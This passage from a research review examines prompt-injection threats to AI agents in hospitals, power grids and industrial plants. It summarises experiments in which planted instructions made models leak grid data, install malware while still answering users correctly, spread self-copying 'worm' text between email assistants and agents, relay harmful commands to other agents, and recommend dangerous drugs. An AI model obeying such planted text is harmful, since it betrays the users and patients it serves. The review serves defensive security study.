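For interference with procedures, they set integrity to 0.56, the weight for a high loss, and confidentiality and availability to zero. The impact score is therefore 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score and rounding up to one decimal place gives 7.5, which CVSS rates as high.

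### Most paths have the same score

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session (5.9) and flooding the assistant with prompts (6.5). The 13 branches also share an exploitability of 3.89, the highest the formula allows. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that threats "consolidate into a small number of dominant paths", but most of their branches tie for the highest score.

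They attribute the ties to their modelling choices. They assumed that attackers could reach the systems over a network and that no controls were in place yet, and they gave each goal a single high impact rating. In their view, the structure of the trees and the change in score after adding controls matter more than the starting score.

Weak authentication, poor session management and prompt injection each appear in the trees for all three goals, and the paths often run through the login boundary and the orchestrator. Fixing a shared weakness could therefore help in several places, but it won't always lower the score. In the tree for blocking access, interfaces that accept unlimited requests also score 3.89, so if the hospital fixed only its authentication, an attacker could use them instead and the score would stay the same.

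### What the controls achieve and cost

Nagaraja and Bahsi then rescored the prompt injection path with different sets of controls in place. They rated the burden of each control from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, new infrastructure, ongoing operation and inconvenience to users.

| Controls | Path exploitability | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | n/a |
| Tie each session to the user's device | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
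| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden the handling of prompts only | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden the preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to devices makes an infected computer less useful to an attacker, who can still switch to a hijacked account. Hardening all five preconditions also involves measures such as multi-factor authentication, narrower access rights and stronger protection of web traffic. Developers would harden prompt handling by normalising incoming text, putting instructions and data in separate fields and filtering attempts to override the instructions.

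Human approval seems to add nothing only because hardening the preconditions has already brought the path down to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi don't report what happens when a hospital combines better prompt handling with human approval but doesn't harden the preconditions. Their formula would give min(3.89, 1.62) = 1.62, the same as hardening all five preconditions. How much a control appears to help therefore depends on which other controls the hospital has already added.

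They also considered mitigations for the orchestrator path. Lists of permitted tasks, task-order checks, integrity checks on shared context and signed replies from agents brought the path's score to 1.62 without hardening any preconditions. Hardening every precondition gave the same score. This favours limiting what the orchestrator will execute, at least in theory.

The cost column gives the range of cost levels for the individual controls in a set, not the set's total cost. For example, hardening all five preconditions has a listed cost of 2–3, although tying sessions to devices, one of the measures in that set, has a cost of 3 by itself. The column therefore can't be used to find which set gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, which was one of the paper's research questions.

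### Problems with the scores

CVSS was designed for flaws in specific software, and a leaf such as "malicious user" is not such a flaw. When no published flaw matched a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi chose a similar one. For prompt flooding, they had to derive a CVSS 3.1 score themselves. They acknowledge that CVSS cannot directly represent agents stuck in loops or requests that run up the cost of a service, and they suggest repeating the exercise with version 4.0.

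Small assumptions can change the result. If infecting the doctor's computer required her to open an attachment, that leaf's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.84, and the whole path's score would fall from 7.5 to 6.5, which CVSS rates as medium.

A model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, but CVSS has no factor for this variation. Scoring an attack path by its lowest-scoring step also fails to account for the number of steps. If two independent steps each succeeded half the time, an attacker would complete both only a quarter of the time, but this rule would treat the pair as no harder than one of them.

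The complexity rule can make an attack route look safer when it hasn't changed. Suppose there are two equally easy preconditions and the hospital hardens one. The vote is now tied, and the paper treats ties as high complexity, which lowers the score of the execution step even though the attacker can still use the other precondition as easily as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but a cautious defender would treat them as low complexity.

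It matters more that the tree places indirect injection, like direct injection, after control of the prompt channel. An outsider who poisons a medical knowledge base doesn't need any of the five footholds, such as a hijacked account or an infected computer, because the assistant retrieves the poisoned text itself. Multi-factor authentication wouldn't stop this attacker. If the tree dropped the precondition for indirect injection, the path would still score 7.5 after the hospital had hardened all five footholds. Better prompt handling would reduce the score to 5.9, and adding human approval would reduce it to 5.3. Since about 30 of the 36 cases in the kill-chain table began with indirect injection, this is probably the attack that hospitals most need to compare.

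The model also leaves out lateral movement into external systems, because Nagaraja and Bahsi fix the relevant CVSS setting so that all harm stays within the assistant's own security domain. Their trees are useful as an early design checklist, which a team can use to see whether its expensive login controls leave the orchestrator exposed. The scores depend too much on assumptions to serve as estimates of likelihood.

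### False reports and leaked data in the power grid

*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) presents two threat models, the first of which involves an outside attacker. In this scenario, a utility uses a language model to process messages from the public. The attacker can alter incoming messages and knows roughly what the system is for, but never sees its answers. The attacker aims to mislead the grid's operators, for instance by making the model classify a blackout report as a thank-you letter.

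Li and colleagues' other threat model concerns domain knowledge, the grid data that developers put in the model's instructions. An attacker who is allowed to query the assistant tries to make it reveal this data. The researchers expect this attacker to usually be an insider, because a utility should not give sensitive data to a public chatbot. They exclude general jailbreaks because these are not specific to power grids.

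The researchers tested the effect of false data using 423 messages drawn from public news. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) had to decide whether each message described an incident at a renewable energy facility. Without interference, the models did about as well as an earlier classifier built for the task, which was right 88.5% of the time. The researchers then added text to every message telling the model how to answer.

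| Added instruction | Accuracy of the five models | Share of real incidents reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9–93.8% | 83.7–93.1% |
| Answer "no" | 52.2% | 0% |
| Answer "yes" | 47.7–59.3% | 100% |
| Reverse the answer | 33.5–43.4% | 41.5–91.1% |

All five models answered "no" to every message, so they missed every real incident. Their accuracy was still 52.2% because that share of the messages described no incident.

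The models did not always comply fully. When told to answer "yes", Gemini 2.0 still correctly answered "no" to about 49 of the 221 messages that described no incident. When told to reverse its answers, GPT-4 answered "yes" to nearly everything, so the attack mostly produced false alarms.

For the extraction test, Li and colleagues gave the models public data on American electricity meters and told them to release only summaries. Each model refused all 100 direct requests for the raw data but disclosed all of it in all 100 attempts with a crafted request. The refusals were therefore poor evidence that the data was safe, and leaving data out of a model's input protects it more reliably than telling the model to keep it secret.

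These results show that the models were easy to mislead when nothing else protected them. The researchers did not connect the models to a grid or include an operator or filter, and they used only one wording for each attack. The models are also old by 2026 standards. The attacker in the test could alter every message, which would be difficult in practice. Hiding a real turbine fire would require altering all the reports about it, whereas one message could be enough to raise a false alarm. An operator might also notice the fire from the turbine's own instruments.

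### When the agent and its safety check share false data

Later work has moved from models that classify text to agents that propose actions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, describes a shift in power systems research towards agents that call engineering software and help with planning, operations and restoring supply. According to Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, the usual safeguard is a separate program, which Xia calls a gate, that tests each proposal against a physical model of the grid before anyone carries it out. Xia examines what happens when the gate relies on the same false data as the agent.

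The setting is a local grid with many solar installations. Operators sometimes limit solar output to keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value, and an agent may ask to lift a limit. The gate takes the estimated voltage, adds the rise that the request would cause and checks the total against a maximum of 1.05. Suppose the true voltage is 1.042 and the request would add 0.012. The total would be 1.054, so the gate should refuse. If an attacker has falsified the solar readings so that the estimated voltage is 1.030, the gate calculates 1.042 and approves. (These voltages are invented.)

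Grid software tests for bad data by comparing readings with one another, but local grids have few instruments, so there are few other readings to compare with a false one from a solar installation. The data often passes through equipment vendors' cloud services, and Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three major vendors.

Xia simulated a grid with 26 solar installations and 1,654 requests close to the voltage limit. The attacker controlled the solar readings and knew the operator's model of the grid. A gate that used the standard test for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia then built a gate that added the predicted voltage rise to readings from smart meters, which the attacker did not control. It approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests but also rejected 22% of the safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit.

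Giving the existing software more data was much less effective. Xia fed the same meter readings into the voltage estimate and adjusted the gates to reject equal shares of safe requests. The estimate-based gate then approved 32% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the new gate. Attacks tailored to each gate got 78% of unsafe requests past the estimate-based gate and 20% past the new one.

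Claude models also acted as the agent in some of the tests. They often compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, but an injected note or an error in the records of how the solar units were wired could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. The compulsory gate blocked nearly all of these requests. When the gate was instead an optional tool, the agents called it in 93% to 100% of episodes. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the remaining ones came from the gate's errors.

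This was a demanding test, with requests deliberately placed near the limit and a well-informed attacker. The 95% figure shows that an approval is weak evidence that an action is safe when the gate and the agent rely on the same data. It doesn't show that an attacker could cause a blackout, because the unsafe requests would have exceeded the voltage limit by less than 1.5%. The problem can also arise without an attacker. Xia cites TwinGridShield, a gate that had released no unsafe actions as judged by its own rule, but accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the recorded capacity of power lines was 20% too high.

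### Official guidance for industrial plants

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology is more restrictive than a gate. CISA wrote the voluntary guidance with eight other agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The guidance lists ten types of risk, most of which need no attacker. Sensor data may be poor, a model may become less accurate as the plant changes, and false alarms may distract operators or shut down equipment. Staff may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The list also covers opaque decisions, regulation, compatibility and added complexity. Prompt injection appears only as an example under cybersecurity, so the guidance says much less about planted instructions than the hospital trees do.

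CISA expects language models mainly on business networks and predictive models closer to the equipment. Some modern PLCs already run small trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Supervisory systems may use models to spot early signs of faults, and site-wide systems may use them to predict maintenance or advise operators. These examples include both established and potential uses, so they don't show what plants have actually installed. The guidance also says that vendors increasingly build AI into devices, some of which may need an internet connection. A plant could therefore acquire AI near its equipment without planning to, so CISA wants operators to demand that vendors disclose AI features and let operators switch them off.

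CISA warns against using language models for safety decisions because they are unreliable. A model can produce a plausible but false reading or recommendation, and an operator who believes it may damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. This advice would presumably be the same without the threat of attack, since an attacker only makes the false output more likely to arrive at a harmful moment.

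CISA recommends one-way transfers and intermediate storage that the operator can audit where data sent from a plant to an AI system crosses into a business network. One-way transfers block commands from an agent on the business network, but they don't protect the data once it has left the plant. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more targeted attack, and that network diagrams and equipment lists remain valuable for a long time. The extraction test by Li and colleagues suggests that it would be unwise to put such documents in an assistant's instructions.

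People can still carry the model's advice back into the plant. CISA recommends putting advice from passive systems through the plant's existing process for approving changes. It is more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For such systems it recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. Plants should also be able to bypass the AI and return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should log the AI's actions under its own identity.

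### Newer guidance on agents and plant networks

In April 2026, CISA (2026) and other parts of the US government published a guide to applying zero trust in operational technology. Zero trust is the principle that being on the internal network should not be enough to gain access. The guide emphasises knowing what equipment is present, securing suppliers and controlling identities and access. These measures apply whether or not a plant uses AI.

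The later joint guidance on agents covers critical infrastructure, including the defence sector, according to the US National Security Agency (2026). It lists five groups of risks: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice and called for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions.

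The newer documents deal more directly with agents that can act, which the December guidance mentions only briefly, but they don't loosen the guidance's position on safety decisions. But the research that *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* reviews is moving towards using agents in grid operations and restoration, which are hard to describe as low-risk.

### How a false sentence becomes physical harm

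The hospital attack trees, the grid studies and the plant guidance describe different barriers that an attack must pass after the model. The table assumes that false text or data has already reached the model.

| Setting | What must then fail | What could still reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant | The model accepts the text, and a clinician acts on its advice or on a record that it altered | The original record, or an examination of the patient |
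| Sorting of public messages for a utility | The model mislabels the message, and operators rely on the label | Other reports and the grid's own sensors |
| Grid agent with a gate | The agent proposes an unsafe action, and the gate approves it | Meters that the attacker does not control |
| Plant that follows CISA's guidance | The model gives bad advice, a person approves it, and safety thresholds fail to stop the result | Alternative sensors and manual checks |

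The hospital has the fewest barriers in this comparison, partly because of how Nagaraja and Bahsi drew their trees. They count the attacker's goal as reached when an attack corrupts the assistant's guidance. They count the clinician who reads that guidance as a barrier only if the hospital adds formal approval as a control. A doctor or pharmacist might well question an unusual dose, so patient harm requires one more failure than the trees include. The trees' scores don't measure how often staff would catch the error.

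Xia's experiment is a reason not to simply count the barriers. A doctor who checks the assistant's summary by asking the assistant another question is relying on the same evidence twice. Opening the original record is a better check, unless the attacker has altered the record too. Hospitals may be particularly vulnerable to altered records. An engineer can remeasure the pressure in a pipe, but a nurse usually has no instrument that would reveal a deleted penicillin allergy. If the patient is unconscious, the record may be the only evidence available.

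Plants have more ways to check a claim against the physical world, and CISA recommends training staff to use them, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the workers' own senses. Many plants also have safety instrumented systems, which are separate controllers that bring a process to a safe state when readings pass a limit. These don't depend on a language model's judgement, but attackers can compromise them by conventional means. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) cites the Triton malware, which targeted such systems. If a plant has kept its safety systems separate from the network on which the assistant runs, an attacker would need far more than a false sentence in an email to compromise them.

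## Laboratory experiments on hijacking an agent and spreading to others

The threat models for hospitals and grids mostly describe what happens after a model accepts a planted instruction. Laboratory experiments measure how often a model accepts one and whether the instruction then reaches other agents. Researchers usually build a small system, plant the text and count the outcomes. They can repeat an attack under controlled conditions, but the results depend heavily on the conditions they choose.

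### How a test is built

In a hijacking test, researchers give an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising a document, and plant a hidden instruction in the content it will read while doing the task. The instruction tells the agent to take a forbidden action, and the test includes a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent takes the forbidden action. AgentDojo, a test suite from 2024, is an early example that placed such attacks in realistic tasks where the agent could call tools. Attack success rates for 2024 models are of little use for judging current ones.

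Most tests share the assumptions about trust set out in *What Guides the Agent?* (2026). The user is trusted, but outside documents and tools are not. The agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning it does not set out to act against the user but may mistake outside content for an instruction. The tests therefore cover outsiders who plant content, but not malicious users or agents that exceed their authority unprompted.

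Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, built a test in which a model prepares a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation it can see. A planted memo, such as a launch checklist or an audit note, claims that the offer must include these details. The model is forbidden to put them in the tool call, and the attack succeeds if any of them appears there. The researchers also ran sessions in which disclosure was allowed, to check that their method of detecting it worked.

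In this test, a local program only reads the call that the model proposes, so nothing leaves the computer. In an experiment by other researchers, described below, an attack counted as successful only if malware ran and connected to the attacker's machine. A 50% success rate therefore means something quite different in the two experiments.

### Success rates for a single agent

Dong and colleagues tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. They combined six levels of pressure in the memo with four levels of privacy instruction and ran each of the 24 combinations once per configuration. The models disclosed protected details in 60 of the 120 sessions, and rates for individual configurations ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%. When a model disclosed anything, it disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four details.

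These rates mix sessions with and without a privacy rule. At the weakest privacy level, the closest to having no added defences, the models disclosed details in 20 of 30 sessions. The researchers wrote the memos in advance, and the simulated attacker could not revise them after a refusal. A real attacker who could keep trying would probably do better against the same system.

Testing a complete agent takes more work, so samples are often smaller. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) planted instructions in the documentation of software projects, which coding agents are designed to follow. For each trial, the researchers had to deploy a full agent, transfer files and check the result by hand, so they ran only seven trials per condition. They report high success rates in most conditions, but even seven successes in seven trials are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 60%.

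Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested more models and used a stricter criterion. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware. The 18 models tested, all from July 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the direct test, the attacker typed the instruction to the agent. In the retrieval test, the researchers hid the instruction in a document, in tiny white text on a white background. An innocent user then asked a question that led the agent to retrieve the document.

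The paper reports that 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to the direct attack and 15 (83.3%) to the retrieval attack. The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. An attack that worked 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 independent runs.

In the paper's detailed results, summed across all models, the direct attack succeeded with 80 of 108 combinations of model and prompt (74%), and the retrieval attack with 63 (58%). The paper counts both Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Flash as vulnerable to the retrieval attack, although only one of six prompts worked on Claude 4 Opus and all six worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This difference may matter little to an attacker who can try many wordings, but it would matter more to one who gets a single chance before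 somebody notices.

The attack usually left no trace in the answer that the user saw. The paper reports this for 100% of the vulnerable models, but that figure is also a share of models, not of attacks. In the detailed results, the model answered the user's question correctly in 58 of the 63 successful retrieval attacks. In the direct test, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

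None of the six prompts was tailored to a particular model, so an attacker who adapted the wording might well have had more success. But newer models have since replaced those tested, and the results do not necessarily apply to them.

### Morris II: an email that copies itself

A hijacked agent affects other agents only if its output carries the instruction to them. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II to test whether this could happen between email assistants. They named it after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 by copying itself from one computer to the next. Morris II is a piece of text that makes a model do something harmful and repeat the text in its output.

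The assistants in the experiment answer email automatically. Each one stores its user's correspondence in a database, and when a new email arrives, it retrieves the most relevant earlier emails and gives them to the model as background. Suppose an attacker sends Ana an email containing an instruction for the model, and her assistant stores it. Later, Ben writes to Ana about something that seems related. Her assistant retrieves the attacker's email, and the model follows the instruction. The reply to Ben contains a copy of the instruction, along with email addresses and phone numbers from Ana's other correspondence. Ben's assistant stores the reply, and the process can start again with the next person who writes to Ben, without Ana or Ben having to click on anything.

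For the attack to work, the assistant must retrieve the poisoned email, and the model must then copy the text and leak data. Cohen and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of these two steps and called the result the propagation rate. They used 50 real emails from one author's account and varied how many emails the assistant retrieved. With Google's Gemini Pro, retrieving more emails made the first step more likely but the second less likely.

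| Emails retrieved | Chance of retrieving the poisoned email | Chance that the model copies it and leaks data | New assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | One per 10–20 incoming emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One per 2–5 incoming emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one per 10 incoming emails |

An assistant that retrieves more emails is more likely to include the poisoned one, but the model is then less likely to follow its instructions. With Gemini, the worm spread best when the assistant retrieved an intermediate number of emails. GPT-4 copied the worm's text every time when given 10 emails or fewer. With longer inputs it did so 30% to 50% of the time, which the researchers translate into one new infection per two to five incoming emails.

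The scoring counted a copy only if it reproduced the attacker's text exactly, although an inexact copy might also have worked. It was more lenient about leaks, where a single phone number or address was enough.

In another version, the attacker hid the instruction in an image, and the model's output made the assistant forward the email immediately, without waiting for someone like Ben to write.

Cohen and colleagues ran their experiments on virtual machines on their own laptops, against an application they had written. Each query behind the figures in the table tested a single step of the worm's spread, from an infected assistant to one correspondent. The results show that each step can work. How far the worm would spread also depends on how many people use an assistant that stores incoming mail and answers it without asking the user.

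A later version of the research, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), appeared at ACM CCS, a major computer security conference. Its abstract reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days and calls the spread "super-linear". The highest rate measured in 2024 was one new infection per two to five incoming emails. At that rate, an assistant would have to answer 40 to 100 emails to infect 20 others, and more if some came from the same people.

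If every correspondent used a vulnerable assistant, each infected client would infect 20 others, and the outbreak would grow rapidly. If only one correspondent in 20 did, each infected client would infect about one other on average, too few for the outbreak to keep growing.

### Prompt Infection: spread within one application

Morris II spreads between different people's assistants, whereas *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) examines applications in which several agents work on one user's request. The first agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and others then plan, summarise, edit and write. Only the first agent takes in outside material directly, so a designer might assume that the others are safe.

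The planted text in this experiment contains instructions for each agent to drop its original task, do work assigned according to its tools, and pass the text on. It also includes a kind of shared notepad where each agent can add what it finds. In the data theft test, the agent that reads the document passes on the text, a database agent adds customer records to the notepad, and a coding agent writes a program to send the records out. The attack counts as successful only if all three agents complete their steps.

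Lee and Tiwari compared this with a simpler attack that tells the first agent what to say to the second but contains no instruction to keep copying itself. They ran both attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 120 user requests. In some runs every agent received the full message history, and in others each received only part of it.

When all agents shared the full history, copying was helpful but not essential, because later agents could read the original instruction. The self-copying attack did better for scams, false content and malicious links, by 13.92% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5. For data theft in longer chains, the simpler attack did better by an average of 8.48%. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to reproduce the whole text gave each agent another opportunity to make a mistake.

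When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on would stop the spread. The simpler attack rarely got past the second agent.

The paper also concludes that a stronger model is not necessarily safer. GPT-3.5 resisted the attack more often overall, yet the paper describes GPT-4o as "significantly more robust" because it ignored 66% of self-copying attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. These percentages come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are probably shares of failed attacks, not of all attempts. If so, attacks on GPT-4o failed mostly because it ignored the instruction, while GPT-3.5 more often tried to follow it but did so incorrectly. An attacker needs a model capable enough to carry out a complicated instruction.

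Lee and Tiwari then simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They infected one agent by overwriting its standing instructions. The software retrieved three items at a time from each agent's memory, based on how recent, relevant and important they were. The model rated their importance. When the planted text manipulated the importance rating, it reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by about turn 5 and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. It spread rapidly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

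Without the manipulation, the infection quickly died out. The agents had received the text, but the software seldom retrieved it, so they stopped repeating it. Morris II had much the same limit, because the worm depended on a database search returning the poisoned email.

### When another agent passes on the command

In both of these experiments, each agent receives text written to manipulate it. Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether an agent would run a harmful command simply because another agent asked it to. In their third test, one agent answers the user's questions and reads documents but cannot use the command line. It can ask a second agent, which can use it, to perform a job. The poisoned document leads the first agent to pass on the malicious command, and the second agent receives the command without the persuasive text.

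All 18 models ran the malware in this arrangement at least once. They included Llama 4, which had resisted both other attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which had resisted the retrieval attack. The paper concludes that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them than to people.

The results are more mixed when counted by successful prompts instead of vulnerable models. The table shows how many of the six prompts worked on each route for selected models, with totals for all 18.

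| Model | Typed by a user | Hidden in a document | Relayed by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All 18 models | 80 of 108 (74%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Overall, the relayed command worked only slightly more often than the one typed by a user. Relaying made the command more effective against six models and less effective against five, and made no difference for seven. The six included the models that were hardest to attack directly. This is worrying for a company that chose a model because it refuses harmful commands, since relaying removed much of that model's advantage.

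The result is better supported than its explanation in terms of trust between agents. Lupinacci and colleagues say that the structure of the agents stayed the same and that their test isolates this trust, but the second agent received different input from the agents in the other tests. The typed and hidden prompts used odd spelling, urgent demands or orders to ignore prior knowledge, any of which might prompt a refusal. In the relay test, the second agent received only the command, and its standing instructions said that other agents would call on it to perform operations. A model that refused in the other tests could have complied in this one because the request came from an agent, because the suspicious wording was gone or because the instructions were different. Sending the bare command to the same agent as if from a user would help separate these explanations.

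The success of the relayed attack depended on the second agent's tool as well as on the model. The researchers repeated the tests on three models with a tool meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. Typed and hidden attacks still succeeded, because the models put the extra command into the tool's input. The relayed attack failed on all three, because the second agent extracted only the network address it needed. When the researchers substituted a file-search program that can also start other programs, the relayed attack succeeded on all three again.

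*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a reason for designers to expect attacks to spread between agents even if the trust explanation is incomplete. In many systems, subordinate agents carry out the orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. The attacker does not need access to the channel between the agents, because a compromised agent sends the harmful request through its usual channel.

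### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments use larger or more realistic systems. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways to attack an application with several agents and tries all of them on a six-agent system that its authors consider representative of those in production. Without defences, 31.2% of the injections succeeded. This is well below the rates that Lupinacci and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in their attacks, systems and what they count, so the gap is not evidence that models have improved.

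*AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-spreading attacks on a copy of OpenClaw, an agent runtime, with five different models. The paper argues that current agent systems already have what a worm needs to replicate. It also predicts that attacks would spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step in real use, because other messages in a busy channel would compete for the model's attention and some platforms would shorten or filter the planted text. The experiments used fixed templates and did not test which parts of the wording mattered, so the reported rates could be too high or too low for particular models.

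Research has also examined spread beyond copies of one program. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies spread across platforms, again in a controlled environment, and the researchers reported their findings to the software's maintainers. On a much smaller scale, *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) compared how Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, processed the original Morris II text and an ordinary email. That comparison concerns the model's internal workings more than the worm's ability to spread.

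These studies make it likely that self-spreading text still works on some systems in 2026, but they don't establish whether the relay effect persists in the newest models. That would require giving one current model the same command by three routes (from a user, in a document and from another agent), with everything else unchanged. Neither an average over 14 different attacks nor a worm test that uses only one route provides this comparison. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, described work on risks between agents as "largely exploratory", while research on securing prompts was well established.

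Another 2026 experiment tested a worm that brings its own language model and exploits ordinary software flaws, rather than hijacking an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the preprint, in which the worm used the model to work out how to break into each new machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the worm made no effort to hide.

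### The arithmetic of a chain

An attack that has to pass through several agents may fail at any of them, but the attacker can try again. The arithmetic below illustrates how these two facts interact, using invented numbers rather than results from the experiments.

Suppose an instruction must pass from an email to an assistant, then to a planning agent, and then to an agent that can send payments. If each of these three steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of succeeding. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.875²⁰ chance, or about 93%, of succeeding at least once.

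Both results assume that each crossing succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful. If all three agents run on the same model, wording that fools the first is more likely to fool the others. In the extreme case, where all three crossings succeed or fail together, the chain works 50% of the time. The chain can also work less often than the results suggest, because an agent may shorten or garble the text when it passes it on, making later crossings harder than the first.

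Repeated tries may not be independent either. If a model responds to the same email in nearly the same way each time, sending 20 copies is little better than sending one. An early failure might also alert someone who blocks the rest. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than one who sends the same email 20 times.

One kind of dependence can raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lower the chance that repeated attempts do. If each crossing succeeds 90% of the time at half of all companies and 10% of the time at the other half, the average is still 50% per crossing. A single attempt on a randomly chosen company would then work about 36.5% of the time, almost three times the earlier figure. But after 20 tries on the same company, the chance of success would be only about 51%, because the attacker almost always gets into the weak systems and almost never into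 the strong ones. A company can't learn which half it is in from a laboratory's average success rate.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The researchers mostly chose the permissions in these experiments themselves. Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agents the rights of a standard user on an ordinary Linux computer. Many companies would give an assistant fewer rights, and the test with the network tool shows that a narrower tool can stop at least one route. Other companies give their agents an administrator's credentials, which would make a successful attack worse than anything in the laboratory. Lupinacci and colleagues also deliberately kept the safety instructions short and general, to test the models rather than the protection a careful developer might add.

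The experiments also had no staff who might have noticed an attack. In Morris II, each infected reply contains the attacker's full text, followed by a list of other people's addresses. An employee who saw one would probably report it, and an administrator might then search for the text and delete it from every mailbox. The malware attacks, by contrast, mostly left the user with a correct answer and nothing odd to report, so staff would have to notice the new program or its network traffic instead. Tests without staff therefore probably overstate the danger from conspicuous worms more than the danger from inconspicuous single attacks.

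Real organisations also mix software from many suppliers. In the older experiments, all the agents in a chain tended to run on one model and one framework, so text that worked on one agent had a good chance of working on the next. Different models, message formats and length limits would break some chains, but this variety could also help an attacker, who needs only one weak agent to start.

Finally, the researchers knew the systems they attacked. Lupinacci and colleagues put the whole malicious prompt into one passage of a document so that the software would probably retrieve it intact. In Lee and Tiwari's data theft test, the planted text contained tasks for a database agent and a coding agent, which an outsider would have to guess existed. Lee and Tiwari point out that the shared notepad could also record which tools each agent has, so a first infection might reveal this information for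 use in a second. But the attacker would need a way to get the notepad's contents out, which may also fail.

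## Experiments with clinical systems and physical equipment

Most experiments on hijacked agents counted an attack as successful when the agent did something forbidden, such as running malware. But a medical assistant can do harm using only the permissions its job requires, for example if planted text makes it recommend the wrong drug. Medical experiments therefore mainly measure how often answers change. Experiments with physical equipment measure whether a command affects a device or process, and for how long.

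### Unsafe advice in simulated consultations

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In each of 12 scenarios, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. These pushed the model towards recommending an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a cough or, for nausea in pregnancy, thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects. In the milder scenarios, the instructions used details of the patient's case to make the treatment look reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, they cited invented studies and guidelines.

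The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it. The models recommended the unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with the injection (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without it. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the bad advice in 75 of the injected conversations. All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku, including all three of its thalidomide conversations.

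The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for "extremely high-harm" scenarios, based on 36 conversations. But the paper lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 conversations, and four "high-harm" scenarios, which would make 36. The two rates seem to be swapped, so the correct figure is probably 93.3%. This doesn't affect the overall result.

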